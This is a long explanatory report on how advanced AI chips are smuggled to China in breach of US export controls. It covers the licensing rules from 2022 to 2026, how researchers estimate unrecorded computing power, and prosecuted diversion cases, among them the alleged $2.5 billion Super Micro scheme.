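# AI chip smuggling and unrecorded computing power: effects on export controls, threat assessment and compute agreements

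## The chips, the rules and who keeps count

AI chip smuggling is the shipment of advanced artificial intelligence processors to China without the licence that United States law requires. The United States began restricting these sales in October 2022 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies and the Chinese military can put into AI. Chinese buyers have continued to get the chips through front companies, resellers and data centre firms in third countries. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that they had obtained the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This uncertainty affects more than export enforcement, because estimates of China's AI capability rely partly on a count of its chips, as would any international agreement to limit computing power.

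### Chips, servers and a common unit

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, which mostly means multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that smugglers want. Its Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, and the later Blackwell generation includes the B200 and B300. The older A100 is still traded, and so is the H20, a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia developed for the Chinese market.

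Buyers seldom handle loose chips. Server makers such as Super Micro and Dell install them in machines, commonly eight in each, along with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and sell the machines as AI servers. Data centres link hundreds or thousands of these servers. Epoch AI values one alleged shipment of about 5,600 H100s at $140 million, or $25,000 a chip. At that price, an eight-chip server is worth around $200,000.

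Chip models differ so much in computing power that analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, measured in dense 8-bit operations per second. ("Dense" means that the figure excludes the gain from skipping zeros, which can double a chip's advertised speed.) A B200 is worth about 2.5 H100e and an A100 about 0.3, so a thousand smuggled chips could amount to 300 H100e or 2,500, depending on the model. Both rates are derived from Epoch AI's case list, which gives a total of 141,000 H100e for about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. If the other half count for one H100e each, the B200s account for the remaining 101,000. The same list gives 126 H100e for 400 A100s.

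The unit measures arithmetic speed but not memory. An H200 therefore scores the same as an H100, although its memory is larger and faster, and an H20 scores low, although its memory makes it well suited to running trained models.

### The US rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. In October 2022 it began to require a licence to export chips above certain performance limits, including the A100, to China. How strict a licence requirement is depends on how the agency treats applications, and this one came close to a ban. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, describes the policy since then as denial by default, barring an approved exception.

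BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. The new package kept the China-wide licence requirement and tried to close loopholes in it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. An important provision, in force from November 2023, required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to that company's data centre in another country, such as Malaysia.

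The United States then introduced two controls and dropped both within months. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up tiered licensing worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April the Commerce Department had also imposed a licence requirement on the H20. Chinese firms had by then imported almost $18 billion worth of that chip, or about 220,000 H100e. Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July, but the trade did not resume, because China itself restricted H20 imports.

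In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS wrote the terms into *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January 2026. The rule replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. One is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The other is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, where TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 rates at about 15,800 and a B200 at well over 30,000, so Blackwell chips remain under the presumption of denial. An exporter who wants the easier review has to meet a long list of conditions:

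- Exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the computing power that the exporter has shipped to US customers in the same product.
- The sales may not delay any US customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test every shipment there before export, though it may test a sample and not each chip.
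- The chips may not serve military or intelligence users, on site or by remote access.
- The buyer must describe its physical security and its procedures for checking customers. If it rents out computing power, the exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

These are checks on what leaves the United States and on what the buyer promises. BIS says it will routinely confirm that the certifications are accurate, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the conditions don't require anyone to report where a chip is a year after delivery.

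Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (quoted in AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The Chinese government was also limiting imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the first approved deliveries came in August, to ByteDance and Tencent, and that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. It is unclear how this fits the US terms, which offer case-by-case review only for users in China or Macau. Hong Kong may be part of the explanation, since it is outside the mainland but US export law treats it as China.

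Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping any. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy a little under 100,000 chips, though H200 prices may well differ from that.

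While the H200 trade started and then stopped, BIS turned to Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries. On 31 May 2026 it stated in guidance that the November 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad was still in force. Some exporters had thought that the suspension of the AI Diffusion Rule lifted this requirement. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains why, in the agency's view, the requirement never lapsed.

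A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers these countries diversion risks, meaning that goods sent there may go on to an undeclared destination or user. Buyers with a US parent are exempt, subject to reporting. The rule also covers remote access, in which customers rent chips that stay in another country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals about 760 H100s, a small installation by current standards. Operators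 who already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

### Four sources of Chinese computing power

Chinese users get computing power for AI, or compute, in four ways, and US law treats each differently.

| Source | Where the chips are | Position under US law, December 2026 | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | China | Legal with a licence, or if no licence was needed at the time of sale | Seller, buyer and, for licensed sales, BIS |
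| Domestic chips, chiefly Huawei's | China | No US licence for the sale, but BIS says their use may break US export law | Maker and buyer; outsiders estimate from production |
| Smuggled chips | China | Illegal to export, re-export or transfer | Final owner and some of the middlemen |
| Remote access | Outside China | Legal below the November 2026 threshold; above it, supplying the chips needs a licence | Data centre operator and tenant |

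BIS claims some authority even over Chinese companies that buy from Huawei, which explains the entry for domestic chips. Its theory is that Huawei's Ascend chips were probably designed or made with controlled US technology, so anyone who uses them risks taking part in the violation. The agency issued that warning in May 2025, with penalties up to imprisonment, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported at the time. The threat matters mainly to firms that do business in the United States. In China, Ascend chips are legal and the government promotes them. Chinese law does not forbid reselling smuggled Nvidia chips either, so that trade is illegal under US law rather than Chinese law.

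Remote access to chips was clearly lawful for years. BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import H100s could therefore rent ten thousand of them in a neighbouring country, as long as someone else owned them. The November 2026 rule restricts remote access but does not end it. The rule also includes statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements, which Morrison Foerster call contestable, so the legality of some past rentals may be disputed.

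Epoch AI counts only smuggled chips in its figure of 660,000. It separately estimates lawful imports and domestic production at roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents combined by the end of 2025. Neither figure includes chips rented abroad.

### Who holds the records

Different parties hold the many records that accompany an AI chip. Nvidia knows which server maker or cloud company bought the chip. The server maker knows its customer and the delivery address. The exporter files a declaration in the US government's Automated Export System and must keep its records for five years. Customs in the receiving country has an import entry. The data centre operator knows what is in the racks and who rents it.

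BIS sees only part of this, because its licence files cover only sales that need a licence. Until November 2026, a sale to a Malaysian or Singaporean company with no Chinese parent generally did not need one. When the agency investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, it had to ask Nvidia for the sales records. It opened the investigation in 2024 and made the request in May 2025, according to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The November rule should give the agency somewhat more information, since overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, the organisations that finally operate or use the chips.

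No public register combines these records or tracks a chip from one owner to the next, although a bill in the Senate would have Commerce track AI chips. As a result, even simple questions about legal or arguably legal sales can go unanswered. When BIS issued its May 2026 guidance, NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that it was unclear how many chips had gone to Chinese companies abroad during the year when exporters thought such shipments were allowed.

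Outside researchers fill the gap with estimates built from company accounts, trade data and news reports. Epoch AI keeps a public dataset of who owns the world's AI chips, and its changelog shows how rough such estimates have to be. Epoch added smuggled chips only on 30 April 2026, and only as an estimate. Two weeks earlier, it had corrected a mistake in how it treated the cloud company Oracle. The mistake had inflated the world total by around a million H100e, more than Epoch's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China.

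Shadow compute is computing power missing from the records that outside assessors can see. Smuggled Nvidia chips usually count as missing because they are recorded under the wrong owner. If a company in Malaysia buys a server and sends it on to Shenzhen, Nvidia's revenue still includes the chips and the export declaration still shows Malaysia. An analyst who adds up world sales gets the right total but puts the chips in the wrong country. An undeclared batch of Chinese-made chips would make the world total too low, because no Western seller's books would include it.

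Shadow compute need not be secret from everyone. The owner of a smuggled chip may have insured it and listed it in an inventory, and some purchases even appear in government files. C4ADS searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted US-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million. One contract, for four A100s, went to a state institute under China's industry ministry. Such a contract does not prove smuggling, since A100s that entered China before October 2022 can still be bought and sold there. The 56 chips are also a tiny fraction of any estimate of the total, and C4ADS notes that restricted chips are often part of large mixed orders, where US regulators have trouble spotting them.

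## How AI servers are sold, and how smugglers buy them

An AI chip usually changes hands several times on its way to a data centre. Each seller deals mainly with the next buyer, so smugglers only have to deceive the seller they buy from.

### From the factory to the data centre

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's processors and joins them to stacks of fast memory in a single package. Contract manufacturers mount the packages on modules and fit the modules to a baseboard, a large circuit board that links up to eight of them. Server makers, which include Lenovo and Asus as well as Super Micro and Dell, build the boards into servers. The finished servers reach users by four main routes:

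- Nvidia agrees supply directly with a large cloud company or AI developer, and a contract manufacturer builds the servers to order.
- A server maker sells to the organisation that will run the servers.
- A server maker sells to a distributor or reseller, which finds the customer. Small resellers often call themselves solution providers, because they also configure and install equipment.
- The first owner sells or leases the servers to someone else.

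| Handover | What the parties record | Where the seller's view ends |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC to Nvidia | Wafers, finished chips | At Nvidia |
| Nvidia to server maker | Model, quantity, serial numbers | At the server maker, unless Nvidia also deals with the final customer |
| Server maker to customer or distributor | Invoice, delivery address, end-user statement, export declaration if the goods leave the United States | At the delivery address |
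| Distributor to reseller to customer | Separate invoices in each company's books | One company further on |
| First owner to later buyer | A private contract, and a customs entry if the goods cross a border | The original sellers normally learn nothing |

The country where Nvidia bills a customer can differ from the country where it ships the goods. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia booked $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to customers billed in Singapore, but less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped there, according to company filings cited in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026). Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing. It now reports revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which does not show where the chips went either.

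Resale is the hardest step for the original sellers to follow, and much of it may be legal. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Nvidia might learn where such a chip had ended up from a warranty claim or a support request. But Nvidia says it gives no service or support for diverted systems, so the owner of a smuggled server has little reason to contact it.

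### What a server maker checks

Sellers differ in how carefully they examine a large order from a new customer, but they usually make their checks in roughly the same sequence. They first check who the customer is by looking at its registration, address, owners, website and accounts. A public register can confirm that the company exists and who its directors are, but most of the other information comes from the customer.

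The buyer then signs an end-user certificate, stating who will use the servers and where, and promising not to pass them on without permission. The seller has only the buyer's statement to rely on, but prosecutors can later bring charges if the certificate is false. In the Aperia case in Singapore, discussed below, the charge sheets accuse three men of falsely promising that servers would go only to the authorised recipient and end users, according to techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*.

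Next, screening software compares the names of the buyer, its owners and the stated end user with government lists. The most important is the US Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The buyer supplies the names to be checked, and a company formed last month to buy servers will not be on the list.

Staff also look for red flags. BIS publishes examples, including an order that does not fit the customer's business, a freight company named as the final destination, and payment by an unrelated third party. A seller can spot some of these in its own files, but others are visible only to the next company in the supply chain. In two of the cases below, the suspicious payments went to a reseller, and the server maker would ordinarily have seen only the reseller's own payments.

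Staff from the server maker, Nvidia or the US government occasionally visit the site, though BIS has few officers abroad. A visit is the only one of these checks that compares the buyer's statements with the physical servers, but most sales never get one, and a visit shows only what was there that day. The visitor may also be deceived. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the $2.5 billion Super Micro scheme used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

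### What the law expects a seller to know

Before November 2026, sales of AI servers to Malaysia and Singapore generally needed no licence. A customer there who sent the servers on to China broke US law. Whether the server maker had also broken the law depended mainly on what the maker knew.

US export regulations define "knowledge" broadly. A seller has it if it is certain that something is happening or will happen, and also if it is aware of a high probability. The authorities can infer that awareness from a conscious disregard of known facts, or from wilful avoidance of facts. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a seller that goes ahead with a sale while knowing, in this sense, that a violation will follow. (A company that ships without a licence its own shipment needed can face a civil penalty whatever it knew.)

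Criminal liability is harder to establish because prosecutors have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A company that ignored obvious warnings could therefore owe a civil penalty without having committed a crime. The maximum prison sentence under the Export Control Reform Act, the main statute, is 20 years.

Neither standard obliges a seller to investigate every customer. BIS guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from volunteering information, but it also says that, where there are no red flags, an exporter has no general duty to verify what a customer says. This is the basis for the argument that the law gives sellers weak reasons to look further. A seller that accepts a well-prepared certificate keeps the sale and has a defence. One that sends an investigator may have to refuse the order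 and lose it to a competitor, and will have created evidence of what it knew.

Caro blames Nvidia's business model, arguing that the company grew by selling to everyone and never needed to know where its chips ended up. Greg Thomas, whose firm ChainSentry monitors unofficial chip markets, points to a compliance culture that has not kept up with the profits available. "The money is just too good," he told Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

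Nvidia's position on smuggling has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), a written testimony, gives the industry's reply in more detail. It says that Nvidia has a global team that checks potential sales for red flags, and that it has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. Its board has a new committee on export controls, and the company has developed software to help detect smuggling. Huang argued that no company can stop smuggling alone because the supply chain is too complex. He also said it was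 "my belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so.

That last assurance is only about belief, while the legal test also covers awareness of a high probability that a customer is diverting chips. A seller can have that awareness without believing that the customer is diverting them. This doesn't show that Nvidia had it, but the assurance doesn't settle whether it did.

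Sellers do risk penalties. In February 2026 BIS announced a penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, for illegally shipping equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. According to Gerut, the penalty was $252 million, twice the equipment's $126 million value. But that case concerned the company's own exports. In the smaller AI server cases, prosecutors have charged buyers and middlemen, and have generally treated the server makers as having been deceived.

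The critics' argument therefore seems right about sales with no visible warning signs, which are the sales a competent smuggler tries to arrange. The rule against wilful avoidance does not cover a seller that never came across the evidence. Since 19 November 2026, the argument has been somewhat weaker for the five countries where US rules now require a licence, because a seller shipping there without one can no longer plead ignorance of the customer's plans.

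### Front companies and false end users

In most public cases, a company with no obvious connection to the Chinese buyer orders servers and names an acceptable end user. The servers go to a warehouse or freight agent, sometimes get new labels, and continue to China by ordinary commercial transport. The alleged $2.5 billion Super Micro scheme follows this pattern on a much larger scale. A contractor has pleaded guilty in that case (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026), and a new indictment connects the alleged scheme with Megaspeed (Viviani, *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, 2026).

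*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, anticipated much of this. It described two ways to smuggle chips on a large scale. Many shell companies could place small orders with distributors, or a few genuine cloud companies could act as fronts and buy in bulk from Nvidia or server makers. Bulk buyers would face stricter vetting, but the study's rough central estimates still had them obtaining about nine times as many chips as the shell companies. In the same estimates, smuggling costs reduced computing power per dollar by 3% for bulk buyers and 20% for shell companies. The prosecutions fit neither model neatly, because several involve small trading firms and resellers that placed very large orders.

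**Hao Global.** This is the best established of the smaller cases because it has produced guilty pleas. In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, told Lenovo's compliance team that the chips were for an end user in the United States, but the actual buyer was a company in Shenzhen, according to The Wire China. Naming a false American end user makes a sale look domestic, so the seller has no export to declare. An international logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

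If every baseboard carried eight chips, that one order contained 480 H100s. Federal investigators uncovered the shipments, and the US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that Hsu and Hao Global had pleaded guilty. The department also alleged that workers in the wider network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

**ALX Solutions.** In August 2025 US authorities arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, accused of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Both face a charge under the Export Control Reform Act, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. The case includes 205 H100s that their California company, ALX Solutions, allegedly bought for a customer in Singapore. A US official checked the customer's stated address and found no such company there.

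Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports*, which draws on the court papers, adds that the recipients named on ALX's shipments never paid the company. The money came from Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million in early 2024. The 2023 order from Super Micro for the Singapore customer was invoiced at more than $28.4 million, several times the price of 205 H100s, so it presumably covered other goods as well. When the Justice Department announced the charges, they were at the complaint stage, before any indictment.

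Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly began working together in May 2023, using a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership". In October 2023, English placed a $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of which allegedly contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The paperwork listed buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance controls appear to have blocked the purchase, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed.

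Messages that Gerut quotes from the court records suggest how the group prepared for such checks. When Kelly remarked that another company had a convincing website, pitch decks and financial records, English allegedly replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. In March 2024 Kelly drafted a pitch for new partners that mentioned buyers in China, and Zheng told him to delete every reference to the country. After an FBI investigation, agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the other two surrendered three days later. As of May, prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

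The failed order supports the industry's claim that due diligence can work, but it is weak evidence of how often due diligence succeeds. Companies seldom publicise orders they refuse, and successful diversions can go undetected.

In the Tampa case, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used a fake property company in Florida to send 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. According to Gerut, law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one to send ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and another to send 50 H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s.

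**EarthMade Computer.** The largest of the smaller US cases became public on 1 October 2026, when federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of this Californian solution provider. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment, which a grand jury returned on 29 September, over servers that allegedly went to China. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that Lui and others allegedly sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 with false documents about their users and destinations. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in the first ten months of 2024.

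One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. At that price, $300 million would buy a little over 1,000 servers, or more than 8,000 chips if each held eight. Lui faces charges of conspiring to violate export law, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. An FBI official also said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, which goes further than the charges require. The Justice Department has not named the server maker.

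### The Aperia case in Singapore

Singapore's main case began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia and possibly beyond. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the tip had not come from any foreign government. Fortune (2025) reported that police and customs officers had by then raided more than 20 sites and arrested nine people, and that prosecutors had charged three of them with fraud.

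Executives of the Aperia Group allegedly lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by saying that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they bought. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) describes a similar charge against Li Ming, a Chinese national who allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to others. A customer that says it will rent out computing power can easily explain a large order, even if it has no other use for the machines.

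Prosecutors charged three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life in July 2026. Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, now faces 11 charges and allegedly spent more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds on a house (Alkhatib, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). On 13 November prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, whose two companies had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). If each server held eight chips, the servers would contain about 7,300 chips, close to the EarthMade estimate.

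The charges are for fraud and money laundering under Singapore law, and the prosecution does not need to prove a breach of US export rules. Its case depends on what the buyers told the suppliers. The Edge Singapore notes that prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing. Singapore's authorities say the servers most likely contained items under US export controls, and have traced the servers as far as Malaysia. The charges do not establish that the servers reached China.

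### Shipments visible in trade records

C4ADS (2026) searched trade records for diversion instead of starting with a suspect. Its September 2026 analysis identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, slightly less than one of EarthMade's servers. An earlier and smaller search by the investigative group AEOW/INPACT (2025) found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, that reached two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia.

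C4ADS counted only chips that the trade records named, so it would have missed any shipped as ordinary computer parts. It says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The alleged EarthMade shipments alone are worth more than 20 times the C4ADS total. The C4ADS data are therefore better evidence of the routes than of the quantity, and they are an outside group's reading of trade records, not the findings of a court.

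They also suggest where licensing may leave gaps. The November 2026 rule covers five countries, including Malaysia but not Vietnam, although an earlier rule has required licences for advanced chips going to Vietnam since 2023. Neither requirement applies to India, so a server maker shipping to an Indian company with no Chinese parent still has to rely largely on what the customer says.

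## The Super Micro case: servers sold to Southeast Asia and sent on to China

In the smaller US cases, outsiders allegedly lied to a server maker to get its products, but in the largest, *United States v. Liaw*, prosecutors say one of the server maker's founders helped them. The case, in federal court in Manhattan, involves about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers that a Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went on to China.

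The first indictment became public on 19 March 2026, together with the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The indictment charged three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". A second indictment, which became public on 8 December, replaced the first and added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. Sun has pleaded guilty. The charges against the others are still allegations.

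### From purchase order to unmarked box

The March indictment calls the buyer only "Company-1". According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and they told executives at Company-1 what to order. Company-1 then placed the orders with Super Micro in its own name, which made it a pass-through, a firm that buys goods for a hidden final buyer.

Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives used encrypted messaging apps to decide how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to keep Super Micro's compliance staff and the US authorities from finding out.

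Such a sale generally needed no licence at the time, so its legality depended on whether Company-1 was really the end user. Company-1 and the defendants allegedly used false documents to show that it was. Two of the defendants worked for the company that was checking.

Company-1's orders grew very fast. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, reports that it was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, accounting for $99.7 million in revenue. That year ended in June 2024, so nearly all of the $2.5 billion must have come in the following 18 months. A Reuters report of 9 October 2026 dates the start of the scheme to around 2024, while China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) gives October 2023, the month in which BIS tightened its chip rules.

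### How much allegedly reached China

The $2.5 billion is Company-1's total spending on Super Micro servers, including any that did not go to China. Prosecutors give a value for the servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went there. That is about five times what Company-1 had spent in the whole 2024 financial year. The $510 million covers only servers assembled in the United States, whereas the $2.5 billion also includes some assembled elsewhere.

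The total that reached China is less clear. Epoch AI quotes the indictment as saying that Company-1 could not store or use everything it was buying, and that "most of the servers" it ordered for the defendants went to China. If "most" refers to value, servers worth more than $1.25 billion went there. The $510 million is the only amount that the March indictment explicitly says went to China.

The surge was probably an attempt to ship servers before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, which was due to happen on 13 May 2025. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. In January 2025, Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he offered to ship "all your 512 x B200" by February.

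Hurrying to ship goods before a rule changes is legal, so these texts alone don't show that Liaw knew where the servers were going. Two later exchanges may matter more to a jury, because prosecutors have to prove that he acted wilfully. In March 2025 the same executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about more arrests. Liaw replied with sobbing emojis and, prosecutors say, kept working with Chang and Sun.

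Converting the money into computing power takes some guesswork. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole $2.5 billion, about 80,000 chips or 141,000 H100e, assumes that half of the chips were B200s, which would supply roughly 70% of the computing power. The indictment names the B200, H100 and H200 as controlled chips, but the 50% share is Epoch AI's assumption. If a quarter of the 80,000 chips were B200s, the total would be about 110,000 H100e, and if three quarters were, it would be about 170,000. The uncertainty from the chip mix is somewhat smaller than this range, because B200s cost more, so $2.5 billion would buy fewer chips if more of them were B200s.

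### Holds, false leases and dummy servers

Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments to Company-1 and started audits as its purchases increased, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly helped to produce false lease agreements that made Company-1 appear to have enough data centre space for so many servers.

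The first audit came in late 2024. Prosecutors say that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee, to carry it out. Super Micro's outside accounting firm had resigned that October, the Justice Department was looking into the company's accounts, and the company was at risk of losing its Nasdaq listing.

A stricter audit followed in August 2025. By then the real servers were allegedly in China, so Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with dummy servers, non-working copies in Super Micro boxes. Sun estimated that the job would need about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. The Justice Department says the defendants staged thousands of dummies during the scheme.

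The auditor may not have looked at many of the staged servers. According to the indictment, a member of Super Micro's compliance staff was off site during the audit, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* that Sun sent this person photographs and videos of the servers. Sun told Liaw afterwards that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly replied, "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days.

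Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $250,000 for an eight-chip server, which would make 2,107 servers worth around $530 million, or about a fifth of what Company-1 bought. That is close to the $510 million that allegedly went to China in the spring, though this may be a coincidence. Even an honest count of 2,107 servers would still have left most of Company-1's purchases unaccounted for.

In December 2025 BIS sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to peel off and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Sun then met the officer, introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm, and answered questions.

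This visit probably did not fool anyone for long. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 8 December 2026 that the investigation had been going on for more than a year (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). It had therefore probably started by the time the officer arrived, and the first indictment came about three months after the visit.

The August audit is more worrying for export enforcement because Company-1 allegedly passed it and kept buying. The dummies could work only because the servers were supposed to be in storage. A boxed copy needs the right shape and sticker. An auditor can switch on a real server and read its serial number and the model of each chip, which is impossible with an empty case. An auditor who picked a few dozen boxes at random and asked to see the servers running would probably have exposed the scheme. But that check takes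 time, electricity and a cooperative customer, and it would not have helped if the auditor was willing to accept photographs.

### What the December indictment adds

The March indictment traced the servers only as far as unnamed customers in China. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names one company for which the defendants were allegedly working, the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, which BIS began investigating in 2024.

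Shao runs a Chinese electronics company that court documents describe as affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military, according to AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Prosecutors say he financed purchases of Nvidia-equipped servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged for the servers to be shipped to China, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for.

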